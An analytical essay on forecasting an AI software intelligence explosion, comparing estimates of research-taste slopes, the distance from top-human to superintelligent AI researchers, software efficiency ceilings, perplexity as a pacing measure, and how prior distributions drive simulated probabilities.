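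Tests based on published work are hard to run cleanly. Commenters on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* pointed out that most of the papers it used were published before most of the models' training cutoffs. One commenter was fairly sure that the models hadn't memorised any of the papers, and worried more about the small number of papers and about not getting the models' best work. Even a clean test can only cover research that humans thought worth doing, so an AI would get no credit for proposing a better experiment that nobody had run.

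The forecasters' most recent evidence about the slope came from a P-Zero Research evaluation that was still unpublished when they used it in August 2026. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland raised both the slope and the spread in response, and the results also influenced Halstead's figures. Kokotajlo kept his slope at 3 because it was already higher than theirs.

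Opus 5 matched experts on P-Zero's tasks but scored close to chance on *TASTE*. Differences in difficulty or the small number of pairs in *TASTE* may explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that AI has good taste mainly where someone can check the answer, because training can reward good taste there. The slope for research as a whole would then be lower than the estimate from P-Zero's tasks. The size of the difference would depend on the share of AI research that has checkable results, which is higher for work on making models more efficient than for work on AI safety.

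P-Zero's comparison helps to place AI within the human range, where a single test can measure its level and a series of tests could measure its slope. But even if an AI matches the experts, that doesn't tell us how far the slope continues above them. More general tests of research work have a similar limit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of the six models it tested on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees. If a model did meet that standard, we still wouldn't know how much better than an employee it was.

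Kwa has called for experiments on research taste and thinks they are now possible. The most direct one would give an AI and several human researchers the same compute, let each choose which experiments to run, and compare how much they improve the software. If the same AI wrote all the code, differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result. The comparison would measure taste as the model defines it, as value per experiment, and scores could exceed the human level. But it could only test AI systems that already exist, so a company couldn't measure the value of a researcher 9 SDs above the median until it had built one.

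## The distance from human-level AI to superintelligence

Kwa's example of a researcher 9 standard deviations above the human median is close to what the AI Futures Model calls a superintelligent AI researcher. To estimate how long AI would take to reach that level from the level of the best human, a modeller needs estimates of both the distance and the speed of progress. Modellers have not agreed on a unit for the distance. They have used shares of tasks, years of human work, multiples of the gap between ordinary and top experts, and effective compute.

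### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Measuring the distance in effective compute comes from earlier forecasts of when AI would match people. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and counted better algorithms as extra compute. Tom Davidson built on this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and guessed the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do them all.

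As effective compute grows across the gap, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Suppose the gap is four OOMs and effective compute would grow by one OOM a year without AI's help. Crossing the gap then takes less than four years, and how much less depends on how useful the partly automated research is.

This scale measures the share of tasks AI can do, so it stops at 100%. An AI that does every task about as well as a competent professional scores the same as one that does every task far better than anyone alive. As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, Davidson's main model was not meant to predict what happens after full automation. A separate part of the 2023 report gave a 65% chance that software alone would then set off a runaway acceleration, typically adding two to three OOMs of effective compute. But the share of tasks can't rise any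 further by then, so estimating how much ability those OOMs add requires another method.

### Years of human work

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, if neither their numbers nor their hardware grew. They then divided each estimate by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

| From | To | Human-only years (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI, start to end |
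|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5x to 25x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25x to 250x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x to 2,000x |

The four-year estimate is based on guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. It might lack nothing, since people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. It might need new training environments, which would take humans about two years to build, or about five if training in them used much more compute. Or it might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. The estimate for this is also about five years, because deep learning had overcome many similar barriers within a decade.

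The 19 years come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that automating a median researcher at an AI company would take the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that matching the company's best researcher would take 5 more. Cumulative research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. They defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so cumulative research has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

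$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

The result depends heavily on the 5-year guess. Changing it to 10 years gives a result of 60 years. The forecasters' range for the guess, 1 to 25 years, gives 2.3 to 394 years, which is almost exactly the interval in the table. That interval therefore mostly reflects their uncertainty about a step within the human range.

Artificial superintelligence has to surpass the best professional at every cognitive task by a similar margin. They guessed that this jump was about one and a half times as big as the previous one, and thought the upper end of the resulting interval, a million years, was probably too high.

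In the median forecast, more than a century of human work takes about 13 months. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated a shorter distance from superhuman to superintelligent researcher than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, at 11.5 human-only years. But they expected slower progress, with this step taking a year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to take less than four months.

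Human-only years are easy to picture, but the unit becomes unusable as AI surpasses people. AI would eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, Kokotajlo and Lifland note, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The human-only time for such a discovery is infinite, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were not sure how to handle this.

### Multiples of the human gap

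The AI Futures Model keeps AI 2027's definition but measures the distance in effective compute. With Lifland's December 2025 medians, the conversion for a superintelligent researcher has three steps:

1. The best human researcher in a thousand is 3.1 SDs above the median.
2. A superintelligent researcher is twice that gap above the best human, which is another 6.2 SDs, or 9.3 above the median.
3. AI gains about 1.35 SDs of research taste per OOM of effective compute, so the distance is 6.2 / 1.35, or about 4.6 OOMs. That is a gain of about 40,000-fold.

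This calculation depends only on the slope of research taste, not on the value of the best researcher, because both the gap and the progress are measured in standard deviations. With Kokotajlo's slope of 3 instead of 2.1, the distance shrinks to 3.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,600.

The same rule applies to general superintelligence, but with virtually all cognitive tasks in place of research. The forecasters describe how the model converts research ability into general ability as very rough.

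By Lifland's figures, 4.6 orders of magnitude is about three years of progress at the recent pace, while AI 2027 put the same gap at 19 years. Part of the difference is that AI 2027's estimate assumes no growth in hardware or staff, while both grew a great deal in recent years.

The amount of progress in an order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute also varies between models. If the AI Futures Model's 1.7 OOMs a year and Forethought's one OOM a year describe the same recent progress, one OOM in Forethought's model equals 1.7 OOMs in the AI Futures Model.

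### What a millionfold gain would buy

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that a millionfold gain in effective compute would yield 1,000 times as many AI copies, running four times as fast, with an improvement in ability about three times the gap between the median expert and a top expert.

Together, the copies and the speed would supply 4,000 times as much thinking. A definition based only on the human gap leaves this out, although that much thinking could transform research even if no single copy were superintelligent. ASARA is the reverse case, with 900 times the labour and no improvement in quality.

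If three gaps take six orders of magnitude, two gaps take four, which is close to the 4.6 in the AI Futures Model. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because both depend on the assumption that AI keeps gaining ability above the human range at a steady rate, measured in human gaps.

The distance is far longer if ability is measured by rank order, where each order of magnitude (OOM) makes the AI's level of ability ten times rarer among people. On a bell curve, about one person in $10^{20}$ would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so an AI that starts as capable as the best person in a thousand needs 17 OOMs to reach that level. Redwood Research considers the rank-order scale too cautious at such levels.

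The importance of this disagreement depends on $r$, the returns to software research. The table below applies Forethought's medians for the other parameters to each distance. It treats an OOM as meaning the same thing in every model, keeps $r$ constant, and ignores any ceiling on software.

| Distance | Time if $r$ is 1.2 | Time if $r$ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 OOMs (Kokotajlo's slope) | 3.4 months | 8.5 months |
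| 4.6 OOMs (Lifland's slope) | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 17 OOMs (rank order) | 9 months | More than 500 years |

Even an enormous error in the estimated distance changes the forecast by only a few months if progress accelerates, because the last orders of magnitude go by fastest. If progress slows, the same error could mean that superintelligence never arrives without more hardware.

### People, apes and chess players

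Several of these estimates extrapolate from the spread in ability among human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best people rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25x, of which 3.25x came from research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that ability clusters near an upper limit, and guessed that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans.

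One estimate of this distance rests partly on an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Similarly, the best possible human might be about as far above today's top researchers as they are above their ordinary colleagues. This argument was presented as highly speculative. It makes it unlikely that the best living researcher is exactly at the limit of ability, but it can't establish whether that limit is twice as high or a thousand times as high. Humans also share one basic brain design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what another design could do.

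Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests a much shorter distance, but it doesn't give a usable number of OOMs. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, or half an OOM larger, and chimpanzees do no science. If brain size corresponds to compute and explains the difference, a small increase in effective compute could take AI from the level of top experts to something they couldn't follow. But size alone can't explain the difference, because an elephant's brain is larger than ours. Humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and a person who grew up without either would not do science. The comparison does show that a modest biological change can have huge consequences over a long time.

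Chess has the kind of scale that research lacks. In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91% anywhere on the scale. The scale continues above the best human because programs can play each other.

The definition of superintelligence as twice the human gap can also be applied to chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and a grandmaster must have reached 2500. If the median professional is a 2500 player, superintelligence at chess begins at about 3650. That is roughly the rating of the strongest programs on computer rating lists, though those lists are only loosely tied to human ratings. If the median is a strong club player at 1800, superintelligence begins above 5000, and no program is close. So even with a good scale, the distance depends on which group's median is used.

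Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never match the best programs, so extra effort may not make up for lower ability. For the same reason, they think Forethought's doubling of $r$ for gains in capability is too small, and their own figures imply an $r$ of about 4 instead of 1.2. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because programs can learn it from self-play. Some research questions may also have no answer much better than the one a good human would find.

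### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a scale that does not use human experts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict or compress a vast amount of data. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is as unsure of the next token (a short piece of text) as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones.

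According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 1.0 nats per token, GPT-4 scored 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Between the first ChatGPT and new mathematics, uncertainty about the next token therefore fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 2.0 equally likely tokens.

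On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested using perplexity to set limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be.

Choosing that limit would be difficult because no perplexity score corresponds to human ability. Nobody judges scientists by how well they predict the next word of a document, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal source code. Developers can find out what a model at 0.76 can do by building and testing it, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted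 which capabilities would appear at which score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the examples, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

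| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index differ by 22 points. If that index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, where a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points, the gap is equivalent to a 30-fold gain that loss does not reflect. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so loss ranks those two in the wrong order.

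Kaplan also objected that companies could change the number by training or testing a model differently, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across companies.

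*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release dates. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models. The result was similar for perplexity on code and on web text, so OpenAI's use of source code is less of a concern. But the finding may not hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on perplexity led them to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

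Perplexity might not reflect the distance to a superhuman AI researcher at all. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's models may already predict text well enough for other kinds of further training to take them to that level. Such an AI could then most likely build smarter ones without breaking the proposed limit on pre-training perplexity. They also repeat a problem Pachocki had raised, that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, and without knowing that minimum one can't say what fraction of the possible improvement remains.

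Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because they want AI development to slow down now and any reasonable measure would help. Their position is consistent with Kaplan's objections. A company can use perplexity to tell whether its next model improves on its last in one important respect, without knowing how far either is from superintelligence.

A capability index avoids the problem with reinforcement learning, but it has no natural unit. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, since one extra point may reflect a large improvement or almost none. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models across many benchmarks on a common scale and finds that the best have improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.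 Extending that trend gives a score for any future year, but it doesn't show which score would count as superintelligence.

Forecasters can place superintelligence on a benchmark scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index only by using a conversion from another source. At 15 points per order of magnitude, Lifland's 4.6 orders of magnitude would place a superintelligent researcher about 69 points higher on the index than an AI that matches the best human. That figure comes from the spread among human researchers and the assumed slope of AI's research taste, not from benchmark results.

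## How far AI software can improve before it reaches a ceiling

Better software alone can take AI to superintelligence only if software can improve that far before it reaches a ceiling. There must be a ceiling, since no program will match a top expert while running on a pocket calculator. Forethought uses "effective limits" for the point where AI software can't become more efficient. It puts that point 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that produces ASARA, and considers this guess especially uncertain.

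Past progress doesn't help much, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost unlimited at first. The standard example is the logistic curve, which describes a population filling up its habitat:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = g\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate without a ceiling and $K$ is the ceiling. Software at 1% of its ceiling grows 1% more slowly than it would without one, and software at 0.01% grows 0.01% more slowly. If software would triple every year without a ceiling, it grows 2.97-fold a year when the ceiling is 100 times the present level and 3.00-fold when it is 10,000 times that level. Published estimates of the actual rate run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so nobody could detect the difference. The growth rate does not fall to half of $g$ until software is one doubling away from its ceiling.

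An observed slowdown in AI software progress wouldn't be enough to show where the ceiling is, because ideas also get harder to find and experiments may run short. A modeller would have to know how much slowing to expect from those causes before attributing the rest to a ceiling.

### Four orders of magnitude to match the brain

Forethought instead compares AI with the human brain. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. If the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, a person uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP in 30 years of learning. Forethought supposes that a company trains ASARA with $10^{28}$ FLOP, about a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest AI company could use by the end of the decade. ASARA's training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

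This comparison also depends on ASARA getting as much useful research out of each operation as an expert's brain does. Forethought assumes this because it fits the definition of ASARA. A company that trains at $10^{21}$ FLOP a second could use the same computing power to run a million brain-equivalents. If it had 1,000 researchers to replace, ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour would take 900,000 of those brain-equivalents.

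Forethought widens the estimate of four OOMs to a range of two to six to allow for uncertainty about both ASARA and the brain. A few months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had estimated five OOMs, assuming a training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP. Every tenfold increase in the compute needed to train ASARA adds one OOM of possible improvement, because AI that is less efficient when it first automates research can improve further before it reaches the ceiling.

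### Seven ways to do better than the brain

The brain isn't the most efficient learner possible. Forethought lists seven ways in which AI could beat it and guesses a range for each:

| Possible gain over the brain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a system of its size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
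| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| More of what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The first gain comes from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers worked out for language models. Under this rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, and takes in about $10^9$ data points if it receives one a second for 30 years. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain trained on much more data could do as well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

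Brains plausibly learn from too little data, because no animal lives for thousands of years. But the rule may not apply to brains, which is why the range starts at a factor of only 10. Counting one data point a second is also a choice, and counting everything the eyes take in would make the brain appear less short of data.

The next two gains come from more time spent learning and better material to learn from. A human AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job, while an AI could do so 24 hours a day. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

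The brain has biological constraints that AI doesn't share. Signals travel slowly across it, each synapse adjusts itself using only what is happening nearby, and the brain can't use the same weights in several places at once, as the transformers behind language models do. But AI has to run on chips with limits of their own, such as slow access to memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and software together, whereas in a software explosion the chips stay the same and only the software can change.

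Forethought roughly estimates that doubling the brain's computation would add about 30 IQ points. Combining all the genetic variants that make some people more intelligent might add 100 points, about as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

AI learning algorithms could become better than the brain's, partly because evolution searches blindly and leaves some poor designs in place. For example, one of the giraffe's nerves runs down its neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The instructions for building a brain must also fit into a genome of about a billion bits, while AI could write a far more complicated algorithm.

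Coordination completes the list. People have to put their thoughts into words, but copies of an AI could share their internal states directly.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, has explained that the sizes of several gains are guesses by people with relevant expertise, which others then reviewed. The gain from better learning algorithms is the least grounded, because it covers every improvement that nobody has thought of yet.

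The totals depend heavily on a few of these guesses. Six of the seven ranges have the same low-end guess, a factor of 3, and together these account for most of the low total of 4 OOMs. At the high end, the estimate for the brain's shortage of data accounts for 5 of the 14 OOMs.

### Why 14 became 10

Forethought cuts the upper total from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. This gives a range of 4 to 10 above the brain and 6 to 16 above ASARA. The gains probably do overlap, since choosing relevant data and choosing good data are partly the same job. Overlap would also lower the bottom of the range, but Forethought left that at 4.

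Another reason to lower the top of the range is that all seven gains are unlikely to be at their maximum together. But they are also unlikely all to be at their minimum, so the same reasoning would raise the bottom. If the gains were independent, and each was equally likely to be anywhere in its range of OOMs, the total would average 9 OOMs, with a 90% chance of falling between about 7 and 11. Forethought's range is centred on 7, so the cut lowers the central estimate as well as ruling out the extremes. Nothing in the paper supports a reduction of that size.

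Forethought also points out that gains of this size would far exceed any on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 100 in three years, and found no gain much larger than that over any period.

Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the paper when it came out, thought the high end was not so extreme. Finnveden added up the ranges and got 14 OOMs, where the paper had said 12. Davidson corrected the sum but left the cut-off at 10. Finnveden argued that these are the limits of arbitrarily powerful technology, for which we have hardly any reference points. Improvements this large do sometimes happen. The cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though Finnveden admitted to picking a favourable example.

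Finnveden also noticed that the GPT-2 comparison measures downward progress (reaching the same ability with less compute), while Forethought's ceiling is for upward progress (reaching greater ability with the same compute). The room for downward progress could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. Slow progress at matching GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how much upward progress is possible. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a high ceiling, and knew of no data on upward progress.

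Davidson responded to the transistor example by saying that early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, while the brain is still more energy-efficient than today's best chips. The brain does about $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about $3 \times 10^{19}$. Ordinary computing hardware could therefore become about six orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, compared with the 14 orders of magnitude in the uncut estimate for learning.

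The limit for software is harder to estimate than the limit for hardware. Davidson and colleagues calculated a hardware limit of about 6.5 OOMs above today's chips from a law of physics and a guess at how many bits each operation erases, though a design that avoids erasing bits could in principle go further. No comparable law gives the minimum computation a system needs to learn to do research, so forecasters have to estimate the software limit by listing possible improvements, and the estimate changes whenever someone thinks of another.

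Davidson also reran the model with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. The chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 was too high but reasonable to use. In reply to another critic, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

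### When acceleration stops

In Forethought's simulation, software slows down long before it reaches the ceiling, because $r$ falls steadily to zero on the way there. If $r_0$ is the starting value and $x$ is the share of the distance already covered, counted in doublings, then

$$r = r_0\,(1 - x)$$

Progress stops accelerating when $r$ falls to 1, which happens at

$$x = 1 - \frac{1}{r_0}$$

With Forethought's median $r_0$ of 1.2, progress accelerates for the first one-sixth of the way to the ceiling. With an $r_0$ of 2.4, it accelerates for the first 58%. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs above ASARA, the middle of Forethought's range, progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs in the first case and 6.4 in the second. Doubling $r_0$ from 1.2 therefore extends the accelerating period by more than raising the ceiling from 6 OOMs to 16 would.

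The table below shows how long software takes to improve by various amounts when $r_0$ is 1.2. It uses Forethought's medians for the other inputs and counts each OOM as a tenfold improvement in the model's measure of software. The middle column is Lifland's distance from the best human researcher to a superintelligent one.

| Ceiling | Time to gain 3 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs away | 3.7 months | 7.7 months | About 7 years |
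| 11 OOMs away | 3.4 months | 5.4 months | 8 months |
| 16 OOMs away | 3.4 months | 5.1 months | 6.8 months |
| None | 3.2 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |

The ceiling makes almost no difference to the first three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement. Lowering it from 16 OOMs to 11 delays superintelligence by only about ten days, and lowering it again to 6 adds about two more months. The ceiling matters most for outcomes that require software to improve almost as far as it can, which is why Davidson's rerun mainly affected the most extreme results.

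Besides ending acceleration sooner, a low ceiling should make it less likely from the beginning, an effect the table leaves out. The last step of Forethought's estimate of $r_0$ assumes a ceiling 10 OOMs away, which gives a median of 1.2. A ceiling 6 OOMs away would give about 0.85, so progress would never accelerate, and one 16 OOMs away would give about 1.4. Forethought uses the same range for $r_0$ wherever the ceiling is, so its simulations include many cases with a low ceiling and high initial returns, a combination that is less likely by its own reasoning.

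The steady fall in $r$ is also a guess, and Forethought acknowledges that it could be too aggressive or too conservative. On a logistic curve, software that has covered five of the ten OOMs to its ceiling is growing only 0.001% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, whereas under Forethought's rule $r$ has halved by then. If real software behaves more like the logistic curve, the ceiling hardly matters until the last OOM or so, and an explosion that starts with $r$ above 1 goes much further before it slows.

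### Ceilings in two other models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has a much lower ceiling. Its default is four OOMs in the table of inputs and five in the accompanying explanation, and users can choose anything from a factor of 50 to eight OOMs. Epoch AI calls the number "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for it:

- **Image recognition.** A mathematical result about how many parameters a smooth function needs suggests that a system could learn to sort images into 1,000 classes with only 40,000 parameters and about $10^{11}$ FLOP. A leading system used $4 \times 10^{21}$, so there would be room for about ten OOMs.
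- **The brain.** Davidson's 2023 median for the compute needed to train human-level AI was $10^{36}$ FLOP, which is 12 OOMs more than a human lifetime of learning.
- **The trend.** Algorithms have gained about four OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that they will gain another four.

The first two arguments give estimates above the top of GATE's range. The image calculation is probably too high, since it in effect assumes learning each class from a single picture. The 12 OOM estimate starts from a much larger training requirement than the $10^{28}$ FLOP Forethought assumes for ASARA. The estimate from the trend is closest to the default, but it is only a guess about how long progress will continue, with no reason given for why it should stop then.

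GATE's ceiling also covers only improvements within deep learning as people now practise it, while Forethought's covers any learning algorithm that AI might invent. GATE measures its four orders of magnitude (OOMs) from the start of 2025. Software progress of half an OOM a year would use up 2.5 of them by 2030, leaving 1.5 for a takeoff that began then. Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on such inputs, not as its own forecasts.

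GATE slows software progress by multiplying its growth rate by the share of the OOMs that remain. With Forethought's medians, each 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate by about 0.05%, but the approaching ceiling reduces it by more than that unless at least 8.7 OOMs remain. Under GATE's default ceiling, progress would therefore slow from the first day of full automation, even with an $r_0$ of 1.2. An $r_0$ of 2.4 would allow acceleration until about 2.5 OOMs remained.

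In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling is on research taste. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), takeoff ends as AI approaches "the limits of intelligence", but these limits usually slow the path to superintelligence only somewhat. The forecasters ignored the limits when estimating how often better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

A rough calculation suggests that such a limit might not matter much. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI's taste could improve to at least 1,000 times that of the best humans, which is about ten doublings. With Lifland's December medians, each doubling of taste takes about four doublings of effective compute, so AI would reach the limit about 12 OOMs above the best human, far beyond the 4.6 OOMs needed for a superintelligent researcher.

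A limit on efficiency could end AI software progress much sooner. If software can improve by only four OOMs, GATE's default, it can't supply those 4.6 OOMs however high the limit on taste is, and the company would need more compute to make up the difference.

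## How the choice of probability distribution shapes the answer

Forethought gives each of its model's main inputs, including the ceiling on AI software, a range and a probability distribution, which sets how likely each value in the range is. It then runs the model many times, with inputs drawn at random from these distributions, and counts how often each outcome occurs. This procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces results such as a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year.

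A prior is a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. Data normally correct it by shifting probability towards values that fit the observations, and the size of the correction depends on how informative the data are. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) illustrates this with an experimenter who drops a stone from a colleague's head height and times the fall at 0.6 seconds, using a stopwatch with a typical error of a quarter of a second. Taken alone, the reading would leave a 16% chance that the colleague is under 60 cm tall. But if the experimenter starts from the known distribution of men's heights, which averages 1.75 metres, the reading leaves the height estimate unchanged to two decimal places.

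There are no data on takeoff after full automation. Kwa wanted to test the simple model for METR on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Without data to update the prior, a simulation's probabilities for takeoff depend entirely on the modeller's beliefs about the inputs and the model's equations.

### Where "about 60%" comes from

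The clearest example is $r$, the returns to software research. Forethought gives $r$ a median of 1.2, which it reached mostly by judgement, and sets the bounds at a third of that and three times that, 0.4 and 3.6. Between them the distribution is log-uniform, which means that equal ratios get equal probability, so $r$ is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Progress accelerates at first if $r$ is above 1, and the chance of that is

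$$\frac{\ln(3.6/1)}{\ln(3.6/0.4)} = \frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 9} \approx 58\%$$

The two bounds and the shape of the distribution are enough to calculate, without a simulation, a 58% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up. Forethought reports this as "about 60%". The chance of three years of progress in one year is also about 60%, but that figure comes from the full simulation, and the match is a coincidence.

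Only the first row below comes from Forethought. The other rows are simple arithmetic and show how the answer changes if the distribution has a different shape but the same bounds, or a different median but the same spread.

| Distribution of $r$ | Median | Chance that $r$ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Uniform in $r$, 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Uniform in $1/r$, same bounds | 0.72 | 33% |
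| Log-uniform, 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.9 | 45% |

A distribution that is uniform in $1/r$ is a natural choice because $1/r$ has as plain a meaning as $r$. $r$ is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and $1/r$ is how many times cumulative research must double for software to double once. An interviewer could reasonably ask researchers for either number. If the interviewer then treated every answer between the same two bounds as equally likely, asking for $1/r$ instead of $r$ would lower the estimated chance of acceleration from 81% to 33%.

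The other inputs have the same problem. If the initial speed-up were distributed uniformly between Forethought's bounds of 2 and 32, its median would be 17 instead of 8, and a typical simulated explosion would go about twice as fast. For the ceiling, Forethought treats every order of magnitude in its wide range as equally likely. If it had treated every *multiple* of present efficiency as equally likely, 90% of the probability would fall in the last order of magnitude before the upper bound.

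These alternatives change the median as well as the shape, so anyone with reasons for a median of 1.2 could fairly reject them. With the median fixed at 1.2, the chance of acceleration must be above 50% whatever the shape, and the width of the range makes little difference. Bounds a factor of two from the median give 63%, and bounds a factor of ten away give 54%. But then the "about 60%" adds hardly any information to the judgement that $r$ is probably a little above 1.

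### Why no distribution represents ignorance

The principle of indifference is the idea that one should spread probability evenly when there is no reason to favour any possibility. It works for the six faces of a die, but it doesn't give a unique answer for a continuous quantity, because a distribution that is even on one scale is uneven on another.

Physicists have also disagreed about how to choose a prior. In a search for pentaquarks, a type of exotic particle, the CLAS collaboration used uniform priors for up to seven parameters on the grounds that this represented "the least initial bias". *Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"* (2008) objects that choosing a uniform prior means choosing the scale on which it is uniform, and that the collaboration chose that scale arbitrarily.

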